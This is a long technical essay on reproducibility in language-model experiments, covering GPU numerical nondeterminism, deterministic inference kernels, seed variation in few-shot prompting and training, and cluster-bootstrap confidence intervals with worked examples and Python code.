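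The paper's abstract describes the first row as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", which readers could easily mistake for the gap between the best and worst scores, but that gap was wider. In just six configurations on A100s, the model solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 problems in BF16, a range of 16.7 points, and 13 every time in FP32. Some of the BF16 spread comes from the benchmark's small size, since each problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32.

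FP32 makes differences rare but does not eliminate them. On MATH500, 2.2% of FP32 answers diverged according to the paper's main text, or 5.8% according to a table in its appendix. With BF16, over 90% diverged.

Running everything in FP32 takes roughly twice as much memory and time as BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before using it. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and gave the same accuracy on AIME'24 in all six A100 configurations.

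### Why long answers diverge and label probabilities barely move

A rounding difference changes a greedy answer only if it reverses the order of the two most probable tokens, so its effect depends on the margin, the difference between their logits. If the margin is g, the first token is e^g times as probable as the second.

Yuan and colleagues report token probabilities from two BF16 runs on the same problem. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The logit gap was 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so the two logits may well have differed by a single step in the first run and been equal in the second.

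*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* measures how often such near-ties occur. Across 2.6 million positions from three models, the typical margin was between 4 and 19, but about 1% of positions had a margin below 0.1. For x below 0.1, the share of positions with a margin under x was roughly ρx, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17 depending on the model. In BF16, switching to a different GPU model changed the margin by a median of 0.063.

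These figures give a rough probability that the next token changes. If ρ is 0.1, about 0.1 × 0.063 = 0.63% of positions have a margin smaller than the shift. Half of the shifts make the margin wider, so the probability is p ≈ 0.3%. For an answer of L tokens, the probability of at least one change is

1 − (1 − p)^L

This comes to 27% for 100 tokens and 96% for 1,000. After the first change, the model continues from a different text, so the rest of the answer can differ by any amount. The paper's fuller version of this calculation uses the whole distribution of shifts, and its predictions were typically about 1.5 times the measured rates.

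With FP32 arithmetic, the median shift between an A100 and an L40S was 0.000018, so a 1,000-token answer would diverge about 0.1% of the time. The share of token choices close enough for the shift to change them falls in proportion to the shift. Ten times more precision therefore gives about a tenth as many changes, but no finite precision guarantees that there will be none.

A few-shot classification experiment reads the probabilities at a single position, so L is 1 and there are no later tokens for the error to affect. If an item's right answer is "dog" and its logit is 0.02 above the logit for "cat", "dog" has 50.5% of the two labels' combined probability. A shift of 0.063 towards "cat" reduces this to 48.9% and makes the model's answer incorrect. If "dog" had been ahead by 2, the same shift would have reduced its share from 88.1% to 87.4% without changing the answer.

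A researcher can therefore estimate the risk in advance by counting the items whose two label scores differ by about 0.1 or less. If a set of 100 has two such items, shifts of this size can change accuracy by at most two points.

The same reasoning applies when an analysis ranks components and keeps the top few. Go and Park (2026) rewrote the scoring formula in *PeekKV*, their method for shrinking the KV cache, in an algebraically equal form that adds the terms in a different order. With up to 8,192 candidate tokens, both forms selected the same top 10%. With 16,384, they disagreed on at most one of the 1,638 tokens that each attention head kept.

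### Splitting a model across GPUs, and changing the GPU

Batch-invariant kernels don't help if the number of GPUs changes. Servers often split each weight matrix among several GPUs (tensor parallelism). In some layers, each GPU still computes complete outputs, which is harmless. In other layers, each GPU computes only part of every sum, and the GPUs then add their parts together.

Suppose a sum has four parts, t₁ to t₄. One GPU working in sequence and two GPUs working together group them differently:

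one GPU: ((t₁ + t₂) + t₃) + t₄

two GPUs: (t₁ + t₂) + (t₃ + t₄)

Adding 1000, 4, 4 and 4 in these two groupings again gives 1000 and 1010. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses the second grouping for every number of GPUs. A single GPU adds the values in pairs, and four GPUs exchange their partial sums in the same pairs.

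The comparison covered twelve configurations, with one to eight GPUs and three batch sizes, using random sampling with fixed seeds. On AIME'24, Qwen3-8B gave an average of 12 different answers per problem with ordinary kernels, 7.87 with batch-invariant kernels, and one when the paired additions were used as well. Batch-invariant kernels alone kept answers the same across batch sizes on one or two GPUs but not on more. This is probably because two GPUs have only two partial sums to add, and a + b always equals b + a, while with three or more the order of addition can change the result.

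Results are harder to reproduce on a different GPU model, because tensor cores from different generations do their internal additions differently and NVIDIA doesn't document how. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* avoids tensor cores. Its kernels, called ReproFuse, use only basic multiply-and-add instructions that follow the same rounding standard on every GPU, in an order that depends only on the sizes of the matrices. Their outputs were bitwise identical on an A100, an L40S and an H100 in all seven test cases.

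ReproFuse covers only the linear layers (the multiplications by weight matrices), so attention can still vary. In a comparison of three language models on four benchmarks with ordinary BF16, between 31% and 100% of problems, depending on the model and benchmark, got a different answer on at least one pair of GPU models. LayerCast brought this below 1% in all twelve combinations. ReproFuse brought it to zero in eleven, and in the twelfth, one problem's output differed by a single token.

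### What deterministic serving costs

By January 2026, both vLLM and SGLang used batch-invariant kernels for their deterministic modes, according to *LLM-42* (2026). The measured slowdown depends heavily on the software and the workload. Thinking Machines Lab's first version took 55 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers from Qwen3-8B on one GPU, compared with 26 seconds for ordinary vLLM. A better attention kernel reduced the time to 42 seconds. On four H20 GPUs, Zhang and colleagues found that SGLang's batch-invariant kernels increased running time by 10% to 33%. Adding their own kernels for tensor parallelism brought the total increase to between 22% and 63%.

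A busy public server may lose more throughput. *LLM-42* describes a case in which a single request for deterministic output forces the entire batch through slower kernels, reducing throughput by 56%. It proposes generating text with the fast kernels, checking it at intervals against a deterministic calculation, and rolling back the output if they disagree. *CoRun* instead pads batches to a repeatable shape. This allows most fast kernels to stay in use, because they already give a request the same result at any position in a batch of fixed shape.

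A researcher running a few hundred prompts locally can use the same idea with almost no overhead. With 100 items and a batch size of 32, the last batch has only four items, so the GPU may add numbers in a different order for those four. Filling the batch with 28 dummy prompts and padding every prompt to the same length keeps the shape constant. Running one prompt at a time is simpler but slower.

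Whichever mode they use, researchers can check it on their own GPU by running one prompt alone and then in a full batch, and comparing hashes of its logits. Zhang and colleagues tested repeatability on L40S and RTX PRO 6000 cards, so their results may not hold for another card or attention kernel.

### Is greedy decoding deterministic?

Papers often treat greedy decoding as enough to make a result repeatable. In a note headed "Determinism and Number of Runs", Go and Park state that all generation is greedy and each number comes from a single run. They ran their benchmarks on one type of GPU with one software setup, so a rerun on the same setup may well match, but someone with a different GPU shouldn't expect the same numbers.

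Greedy decoding chooses each token without a random draw, but the same weights and prompt are guaranteed to give the same answer only if the batch, software, number format and hardware are also the same. In the ReproFuse experiments, up to 25% of the greedy-decoded answers in a benchmark differed between seeds on the same GPU, because the prompts had ended up in different batches.

The prompt may also change without anyone noticing. The standard chat template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so an evaluation that runs past midnight uses two different prompts. In one comparison between GPUs, the difference in date alone caused up to 37.6% of the answers to diverge.

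### Removing the noise or measuring it

Thinking Machines Lab rejects as "defeatism" the view that small numerical differences are acceptable because the model is probabilistic anyway. Its best example comes from reinforcement learning, where one program generates answers and another uses them to update the model. If the two compute slightly different probabilities, the training no longer matches the model that produced the answers. In one experiment with such a mismatch, the reward collapsed partway through training. Making the two programs agree bit for bit prevented the collapse, but so did a standard statistical correction. Debugging is another good reason to insist on exact repetition.

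The case for a deterministic server is weaker for evaluation. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solves anywhere from 11 to 16 problems depending on the batch size and the number of GPUs. A deterministic server would produce one of those scores every time, but there would be no reason to prefer that score to the others, and readers would no longer see how much it varies with these settings.

The model's FP32 score has the same weakness. It was 43.3% in all six A100 configurations, but when Yuan and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 0.7 and averaged 64 runs, accuracy was about 54%. Neither score is wrong, because the decoding methods differ, but the FP32 score is a poor guide to how the model performs when it samples, even though it is perfectly repeatable.

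Yuan and colleagues recommend many sampled runs with error bars when computing power allows, and FP32 when there is only one greedy run. Their data support the first recommendation. In BF16, the standard deviation across configurations was 1.72 points when averaging 16 runs and 0.37 points when averaging 64. With 64 runs, FP32 results varied no less than BF16 results.

To decide between making a study more deterministic and running more seeds, a researcher can keep the seed fixed, change the batch size, number format and, if possible, the GPU, and compare the resulting spread with the spread across seeds. If the standard deviation is 0.5 points from these numerical changes and 10 points across seeds, and the two sources are independent, the combined standard deviation is √(10² + 0.5²) = 10.01 points. Perfect determinism would reduce this only to 10, so running more seeds would be a better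 use of the time.

One run per method isn't enough when the numerical spread is as large as the effect under study. On AIME'24, BF16 scores had a standard deviation of 5.4 points across the six A100 configurations, so one run each can't rank two methods that differ by three points. Using FP32 would make the ranking repeatable, but only further runs would show whether it holds.

Activation patching needs its own check, even though it involves no long answers, because a small gap between the control and corrupted runs magnifies rounding differences. When the gap is just above Liu's cutoff of 0.01, a difference of 0.001 in the patched P(dog) changes recovery by almost 10 percentage points.

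## Why one seed is not enough

Even if Llama-3.2-1B produced identical bits on every machine, it could score 12% with one seed and 90% with another in the control condition of Liu's main task. Liu reports an average accuracy of 51% with a spread of 39 points, which would result if half the seeds scored 12% and half scored 90%. The caption doesn't define the spread, but it is probably the standard deviation across seeds. A standard error or 95% margin of 39 points from ten or more seeds would imply a standard deviation too large for accuracies between 0% and 100%.

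Liu claims that identical labels make accuracy collapse. The claim would be of little interest if it held only for the prompts that seed 42 produces, because other people will write different ones. Rerunning seed 42 a thousand times would only repeat the same prompts. Testing the claim on other prompts requires new seeds, and even ten would provide a good deal of evidence.

Some researchers therefore rely on several seeds rather than exact repetition. In *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation*, Sirivella, Newaz and Melo (2026) compared a small model that applies the same two layers repeatedly with two ordinary transformers. They make "no claim of bit-for-bit reproducibility of individual runs" because some CUDA operations are nondeterministic. They trained each model with three seeds and looked for differences that had the same direction in all three. Comparing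 seeds also accounts for arithmetic noise, because that noise is part of the spread between runs.

But three runs can easily agree by chance. If two models are equally good, one of them will come out ahead in all three runs a quarter of the time. Sirivella and colleagues accept that three seeds are too few for a significance test. Their result for two models of equal size is convincing mainly because the difference is large compared with the spread across seeds. The recursive model had a validation loss (its error in predicting held-out text) of 1.277 and the ordinary one 1.379, with standard deviations of only 0.015 and 0.006.

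### What a seed changes

Researchers use the word "seed" for several different sources of variation, and each lets them generalise to something different.

| What the seed changes | What the average over seeds covers |
|---|---|
| Which demonstrations go into the prompt | Other prompts built from the same pool of demonstrations |
| The order of the demonstrations | Other orders of the same demonstrations |
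| Which test items the study uses | Other items from the same collection |
| Random sampling while the model writes | Other answers to the same prompts, with the same sampling settings |
| Training of the model | Other models trained on the same data by the same method |
| Training of an interpretability tool | Other versions of the tool for the same model |

The seeds in Liu's patching experiment only reorder eight fixed demonstrations, so the 95% interval for recovery, 84% to 112%, covers other orders of those eight but not other descriptions of animals. Liu also checked the choice of layers on held-out seeds, where recovery averaged 103%. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on a lucky order, but the held-out seeds used the same eight demonstrations. To cover other demonstrations, Liu could write a few dozen and use each seed to draw eight of them.

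Running more seeds on the same test items doesn't reduce the error that comes from having few items. Liu used between 20 and 100 items per model. With 20 items and an accuracy near 50%, the choice of items can add a standard error of up to 11 points.

One seed can also control several things at once. In the study by Sirivella and colleagues, it sets the starting weights, the order of the training data, the random sampling of the generated code and the 50 prompts used to test it. The spread in code quality across seeds reflects all four, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

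*TraceLLM* (2026), a study of linking software requirements to other documents, separated two of these sources of variation, the choice of demonstrations and the model's sampling. It drew five random sets of demonstrations and ran each set five times. If runs of one set differ as much as runs of different sets, the variation comes from sampling, not the demonstrations. Performance varied by 0.03 to 0.08. Liu reads label probabilities directly, so sampling adds no variation to those results.

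### How much the demonstrations matter

The best-known evidence comes from *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), which prompted GPT-3 with ten sets of four film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, each in all 24 orders. On the 2.7-billion-parameter version, changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

Much of this came from a bias towards the most recent label. After three positive examples and then one negative, the model answered "negative" almost 90% of the time. In an extreme case of the same bias, Liu found that one correct demonstration raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it was last of eight, but had no effect when it was first. This bias may explain the large spread in Liu's control condition, because an order that ends in "dog" favours "dog" and Liu scores only the dog items. Averaging over both classes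 would probably reduce the spread.

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021), Lu, Bartolo and colleagues showed that an order of few-shot examples that works well for one model can work badly for another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy on a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights and 51.6% on the version with 0.8 billion. When they ranked all 24 orders by accuracy, the rankings for two sizes of GPT-3 had a correlation of 0.05. Using seed 42 for both models therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the prompts they share may suit one of them better.

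The typical effect in recent experiments is smaller. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined ten sets of demonstrations with ten orders and scored each combination on the same 500 test items. They tested GPT-5-nano and open models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights. They measured the effect of order by calculating the standard deviation of the scores across the ten orders of each set, then averaging over the sets. They measured the effect of the choice of demonstrations in the same way, using the ten sets for each order.

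The standard deviation averaged 1.97 points across demonstration orders and 2.25 points across choices of demonstrations. An interval based on reordering a single pool, like Liu's, may therefore miss around half of the variance. Larger models tended to vary less, but GPT-5-nano had a standard deviation of 2.34 points across orders, about twice that of Qwen2.5-7B.

An average of two points also hides large differences between tasks. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) tested five random orders of demonstrations with worked solutions. The standard deviation was below one point for Qwen3-14B on number theory, but 3.6 to 8.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B on geometry, depending on the number of demonstrations. Llama's standard deviation fell to 0.7 to 1.6 points when the demonstrations contained solutions that the models had written themselves, all with wrong answers.

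The paper argues that reasoning tasks become more sensitive to order as the number of demonstrations grows. When the experiment was repeated with new demonstrations, the results supported this for Qwen2.5-14B, where the standard deviation rose from 0.8 to 1.6 points, but not for Qwen3-14B. Five orders give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so both results are uncertain.

Even for a strong model, a single seed that is adequate for arithmetic may not be adequate for code. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) reordered the demonstrations given to Gemini Pro and Flash. At most 0.5% of results changed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but between 32% and 54% changed on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The paper suggests that this is because a programming problem has many equivalent solutions, so some of the changes may not affect whether the code works.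 A researcher can find out whether one seed is enough for a given task only by trying a few more.

*How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) says that it didn't vary the order of its demonstrations, so its results may not hold for other orders.

Wang and Xia (2026), in *Stability of In-Context Learning*, turn the requirement that a result should hold over many draws into a definition. A model is stable on a test item if

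Pr( d(p, p′) ≤ τ ) ≥ 1 − ξ

Here p and p′ are the model's output probabilities after two independently drawn sets of demonstrations, and d measures the distance between them. With τ = 0.1 and ξ = 0.05, at least 95% of pairs of prompts must give probabilities within 0.1 of each other. If "dog" and "cat" are the only possible answers and P(dog) falls from 0.70 to 0.62, the distance by one common measure is 0.08, so that pair is within the limit.

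Stability in this sense doesn't imply accuracy. Llama-3.2-1B scored 0% in Liu's garden-path condition, so it got every dog item wrong with every seed.

### Training the model again

Every run in a prompting study uses the same model weights, whatever its seed. The model might behave differently if it were retrained with a different seed.

To find out how differently models turn out when trained with different seeds, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine new versions of each of five Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million weights, in *PolyPythias*. They changed the seeds that set the starting weights and the composition of the training batches. With the originals, this gives ten runs per size.

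Accuracy was mostly consistent across the ten runs, but the runs often gave different answers to the same question. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. On a test with four options, where chance agreement is 25%, this means two runs chose the same answer on about 62% of the items.

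A single training run may therefore be enough for a claim about average accuracy but not for one about which items a model gets wrong. Claims about particular components are even riskier. Liu identifies layer 10, head 5 (L10-H5, counting from zero) as the most effective single head to patch in Pythia-1B. The heads in a layer are interchangeable before training, so a different head could well have the same function in another run.

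Testing whether the collapse itself depends on the training run would take little compute. Liu also tried all-"dog" demonstrations with cat items, and accuracy was 0% even for the Pythia model with 70 million weights. PolyPythias has ten training runs of that size, all free to download.

Two of the ten runs at 410 million weights were outliers, with sudden jumps in their loss during training. Three seeds picked at random from those ten would miss both outliers 47% of the time. More seeds would show how often such jumps happen, but finding the cause requires repeating a run exactly, as Bertrand and colleagues argue. If a jump disappeared in an ordinary rerun with the same seed, rounding differences would be a likely cause.

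Further training adds its own variation. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), AI agents tried to improve Qwen3-4B-Base by training it further. The base model scored 65.0% on code. After training by the Codex agent, it averaged 63.9% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points. The standard error is 4 points, so the one-point drop is very weak evidence that training hurt the model. After training by Claude Code, it averaged 70.5% with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, which is much better evidence of a change.

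### Training an interpretability tool again

Some interpretability tools also have to be trained, so they have their own seeds even when the language model is fixed. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers try to work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it.

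Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in the seed for their starting weights. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. Features varied by seed in three language models and several kinds of autoencoder, although one older kind was more stable. They conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

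A researcher who finds a feature for sarcasm in one autoencoder has shown only that one training run produced it. Before calling it a feature of the model, they should look for it in autoencoders trained with other seeds. If it doesn't reappear, it might still be useful for predicting or changing the model's behaviour, but a different set of features might work equally well.

### Choosing the seeds

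Reporting only the best of ten seeds overstates a method's accuracy. If accuracies follow a normal distribution, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 2 points, a new method can appear to gain 3 points over an identical one if the researcher compares the new method's best seed with the other's mean.

The gain can be much larger. Lu and colleagues report that the GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights averages 66.8% accuracy on film reviews, compared with 86.1% in a row labelled "Oracle", which is evidently for the best-scoring orders.

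The simplest protection is to write down the seeds before running anything and report the result for every one. Consecutive numbers such as 0 to 9 are best because they leave no room for choice. Liu's list is 42, 0, 1, 2, 3, 7, 13, 21, 55 and 99. Nothing suggests that Liu picked these for their results, but readers have to take that on trust. The patching experiment used twenty seeds, and Liu's reproducibility statement doesn't list the other ten.

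Researchers should also fix the number of seeds in advance. Someone who keeps adding seeds until the result looks significant will find effects that don't exist. If a run crashes, researchers should rerun the same seed instead of replacing it. They should report outliers, as PolyPythias does, because anyone who trains such a model may get one.

Publishing every seed's result also shows how the accuracies are distributed, which can't be seen from an average. Accuracies spread evenly between 0% and 100% would have a standard deviation of 29 points. Llama-3.2-1B's was 39 points, so many seeds must have scored close to 0% or 100%, and perhaps no single prompt scored near the 51% average.

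Searching for a good example order is legitimate if the researcher chooses it on separate items and reports the search. Li and colleagues tried up to 128 random orders on a development set, then scored the best one on the test set. For classification, 16 to 32 orders were enough to reach over 98% of the best possible order's accuracy. A score obtained this way comes from a tuned prompt, so any method compared with it needs the same tuning. The search also has to be repeated for each task, because the best order for GSM8K did about as well as a random one on MATH, a harder set of problems, and vice versa.

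Papers should also define their measure of spread. *Large Language Models are Demonstration Pre-Selectors for Themselves* (2025) prints figures between 4.8 and 8.2 beside its accuracies for Gemma-2 2B with demonstrations drawn at random from the training set, and calls them variances. If that label is correct, the standard deviations are 2.2 to 2.9 points, but if the figures are themselves standard deviations, the spread is two to three times as large.

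### How many seeds

To plan a study, a researcher can run a small pilot and calculate the standard deviation across its seeds, s. For the average to be within h points of the true value about 95% of the time, the number of seeds should be roughly

n = (1.96 × s / h)²

With Liu's control accuracies as the pilot, and the spreads taken as standard deviations, this gives:

| Model | Control accuracy | 95% margin with 10 seeds | Seeds for a margin of 10 points |
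|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86% ± 7 | 4 points | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 70% ± 21 | 13 points | 17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60% ± 25 | 15 points | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 53% ± 27 | 17 points | 28 |
| Pythia-1B | 56% ± 35 | 22 points | 47 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51% ± 39 | 24 points | 58 |

The formula assumes that averages follow a bell curve, which is doubtful for two seeds, so even Qwen3-8B needs a few more. With ten seeds, the control accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 75%. That range is far above the 0% in the garden-path condition, but much too wide to show whether this model or Pythia-1B does better with balanced labels. With a single seed, the result of that comparison would be almost random.

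The pilot's standard deviation is uncertain. With five pilot seeds, the true standard deviation could easily be almost three times the estimate, and the study would then need eight times as many seeds as the estimate implies. A ten-seed pilot reduces that eightfold increase to about threefold. Planning for a standard deviation somewhat above the observed one is safer.

When comparing two methods, researchers can save many runs by giving both the same seeds and analysing the difference for each seed. Suppose each method has a standard deviation of 3 points and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, because a prompt that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. The differences then have a standard deviation of 1.9 points. About 28 shared seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one point, while separate seeds would require about 141 per method. If the correlation is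 close to zero, as Lu and colleagues found for their two sizes of GPT-3, sharing seeds saves almost nothing.

Adding a seed to a prompting study takes only some extra forward passes, so there is seldom a good reason to stop at three. Training takes much longer. Sirivella and colleagues needed about 49 hours per seed on an A100 to train and evaluate their three small models, so ten seeds would have taken almost 500 hours. When runs take that long, a laboratory may be able to run only three seeds, and it should then claim only differences that are several times larger than the spread between seeds.

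## Computing a confidence interval by resampling seeds

Five seeds run on 20 items each produce 100 answers, but these should not be treated as 100 separate experiments. Suppose the seeds score 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. The average accuracy is 60%, and treating the answers as separate experiments would give a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049, using the usual formula for a proportion. A 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side, would then run from about 50% to 70%.

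That interval is much too narrow. If the 100 answers were independent, the accuracies of groups of 20 would have a standard deviation of about 11 points. The accuracies of the five seeds have a standard deviation of 32 points, so the answers within a seed must be related.

### What a shared seed does to the error

All 20 items under one seed come after the same demonstrations in the same order. If that order favours "cat", it makes every dog item harder at once. Statisticians call such a group a cluster, and they measure the resemblance within it by the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the correlation between two results from the same cluster. If each result has variance σ², the average of m results from one seed has variance

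(σ² / m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in brackets is the design effect. It is 1 when the results are unrelated and m when they always agree, in which case 20 items provide no more information than one.

In the example, the standard estimate of ρ is 0.35, so the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.35 = 7.7. The 100 answers therefore give about as much information as 13 independent ones. Using 1,000 items per seed would reduce the standard error only from 0.141 to 0.135, because the seeds would still differ.

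The same thing happens in ordinary benchmarks when several questions share a text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares the usual standard errors for Anthropic models with clustered ones, which allow for the shared text. The clustered error was 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage; 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which has the same 250 mathematics questions in several languages; and only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test.

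Even a tiny ρ can matter if the clusters are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) grouped the 12,032 questions of the benchmark MMLU-Pro into 14 subjects. For one pair of models, ρ was about 0.0002, but the design effect was 1.19 because there were about 860 questions per subject.

### The cluster bootstrap

The simplest correct calculation for the example uses only the five seed accuracies. Their standard deviation is 0.316, and dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 0.141, almost three times the original figure.

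Many statistics are more complicated than an average, and have no such simple formula. The cluster bootstrap works for most of them. It imitates a new study by drawing seeds from those the researcher already has:

1. Draw S seeds at random from the S available, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take every item that belongs to each drawn seed. A seed that appears twice contributes its items twice.
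3. Recompute the whole statistic from these data.
4. Repeat several thousand times.
5. Report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the 95% interval.

In Python, with one row per seed and one column per item, the interval for a difference between two conditions takes a few lines:

```python
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
S = control.shape[0]
stats = []
for _ in range(5000):
    s = rng.integers(0, S, size=S)
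    stats.append((control[s] - garden_path[s]).mean())
low, high = np.percentile(stats, [2.5, 97.5])
```

The code uses the same drawn seeds, `s`, for both conditions. Suppose a second prompt format scores exactly 10 points lower than the first with each of the five seeds. The difference is then 10 points in every resample, as it should be. If the code drew seeds separately for each format, it would sometimes compare high-scoring seeds with low-scoring ones, and the difference would have a standard error of 18 points.

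If the statistic comes from a regression that includes the seed, each copy of a repeated seed needs its own label. Otherwise the software merges the copies into one large cluster. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) took this precaution when resampling items.

Resampling seeds instead of individual trials can change a conclusion. In *Commutator Memory* (2026), a study of steering language models, each of six comparisons had three seeds with ten trials apiece. All six bootstrap intervals excluded zero when the 30 trials were resampled as if they were independent, but only three of the six did when seeds were resampled.

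The effect can also be modest. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared language models on 1,200 pairs of research proposals, in 200 groups of six. Resampling the groups widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, and the order of the models stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples.

Miller regards bootstrapping as unnecessary unless the statistic or the sampling scheme is complicated, and gives a formula instead. In its simplest form, the researcher subtracts the overall average from each result, adds up the differences within each cluster, and then squares, sums and takes the root:

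SE = (1 / N) × √( Σ (cluster total)² )

For the five seeds, the cluster totals are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. Their squares add up to 160, and √160 / 100 = 0.126, which matches the bootstrap result.

### Too few seeds

Both figures are below the 0.141 from the seed averages because the bootstrap treats the five seeds as if they were all the seeds that exist. It measures their spread around their own average, which is generally smaller than their spread around the true average. The usual correction is to divide by S − 1 instead of S, but the bootstrap divides by S. Its standard error is therefore √((S − 1) / S) times the corrected value, or 0.894 times for five seeds.

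More resamples can't fix this. Ignoring order, there are only 126 ways to draw five seeds from five with replacement. In the example, these produce 21 different averages, from 20% to 100% in steps of four points. Going from 5,000 resamples to five million would only estimate the percentiles of this fixed distribution more precisely.

The percentile interval for the example is 36% to 84%. A *t* interval allows for the uncertainty in the standard deviation as well. With five seeds it takes 2.776 standard errors on either side where a large sample needs 1.96:

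0.60 ± 2.776 × 0.141 = 0.21 to 0.99

This wide range fairly reflects the uncertainty that remains with five such seeds. The table gives the corresponding figures for other numbers of seeds. The last column assumes that seed averages are normally distributed and that the interval extends 1.96 bootstrap standard errors on either side of the mean.

| Seeds | Different resamples | Multiplier for a *t* interval | How often a "95%" bootstrap interval contains the true average |
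|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 4.30 | 75% |
| 5 | 126 | 2.78 | 85% |
| 10 | 92,378 | 2.26 | 90% |
| 20 | 69 billion | 2.09 | 93% |

With three seeds, a 95% percentile interval for the average runs from the lowest seed's result to the highest, because the probability of drawing the lowest seed all three times is 1/27, which is more than 2.5%. The seed-level intervals in *Commutator Memory* are therefore probably still too narrow, and the paper uses them only to describe the variability.

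The *t* interval assumes that accuracies follow a bell curve. Accuracies that pile up near 0% and 100%, as Llama-3.2-1B's seem to in Liu's control condition, don't, and the interval can extend past 100%. The *t* interval is still the better default for a simple average over ten seeds or fewer.

Economists have worked on this problem for longer because their clusters are often states or schools, and there may be only a handful of them. *On the Use of Design-Based Simulations* (2026) reports a simulation with four groups in which a test with clustered standard errors rejected a true hypothesis 29.6% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A test that ignored the groups rejected it 17.6% of the time. With very few clusters, a clustered formula can therefore produce more false rejections than ignoring the clusters.

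Cameron, Gelbach and Miller proposed a popular remedy, the wild cluster bootstrap, in 2008. It keeps every cluster and randomly flips the signs of the deviations, with all the deviations in a cluster flipped together or left alone. For an average difference between two conditions, this means randomly flipping the sign of each seed's difference and recomputing the average, thousands of times, then counting how often the result is at least as far from zero as the real average. If the conditions were equivalent, a seed would be as likely to favour one as the other, so the flipped averages show what chance alone can produce.

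Canay and colleagues analyzed this method for a small, fixed number of clusters in 2021. According to *Randomization Inference* (2024), theirs is the only known analysis of that case, and it seems to require the clusters to have quite similar explanatory variables. A few-shot study that runs the same items in the same conditions under every seed probably comes closer to meeting this requirement than most economic data. But five seeds allow only 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs. If all five differences have the same sign, two of the 32 patterns (all positive and all negative) are equally extreme, so the smallest possible p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect) is 2/32, or 0.0625, which is above the conventional 0.05 threshold.

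Different bootstrap methods can also disagree sharply on the same small sample. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence* treated its 20 items as clusters. For one effect on harmful answers, an ordinary test gave p = 0.025 and a bootstrap test gave p = 0.18, although 99.5% of the resamples agreed on the direction. A few resamples contained hardly any variation in harmful answers, which made their standard errors unstable. The paper reports both p-values, with 0.025 as the main one. Researchers with so few clusters should choose the test before they see the results.

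### Seeds, items or both

The items are also a sample, since Liu could have written many other dog descriptions. So far we have treated them only as measurements of a seed. Other researchers resample items instead of seeds. *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) resampled items from test sets of 150 to 198, keeping each item's results from every model and seed together. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which intervened on models' activations, also resampled whole items, each with its results at every intervention strength.

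Resampling seeds alone shows how the result might change with other demonstrations on the same test items, while resampling items alone keeps the demonstrations fixed and varies the items. Both intervals are valid, but each is narrower than an interval that accounts for changes in both.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses a simple example to argue against ignoring the choice of questions. On 100 true-or-false questions, one model gets 50 right and another gets 52. Each model gives the same answers on every run, so every rerun would show the second model ahead by two. But the number right has a standard deviation of five over random sets of 100 questions, so another set could easily reverse the order. Wang allows an exception when the questions themselves are what matters, as in a driving theory test whose questions are public.

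The argument for resampling seeds is just as good when the prompts are the larger source of variation. Across many pairs of models and benchmarks, Wang found that when both models answer the same questions, generating different answers typically causes more variation than the choice of questions. This is because the same questions tend to be hard for both models, so that part of the variation cancels out. Averaging over repeated runs then makes the comparison much more precise. Liu's experiments involve no random answers, but the choice and order of demonstrations can cause similar variation.

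When every seed meets every item, the design is crossed, and the results form a table with a row for each seed and a column for each item. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, describes such data with the model

result = μ + a + b + ε

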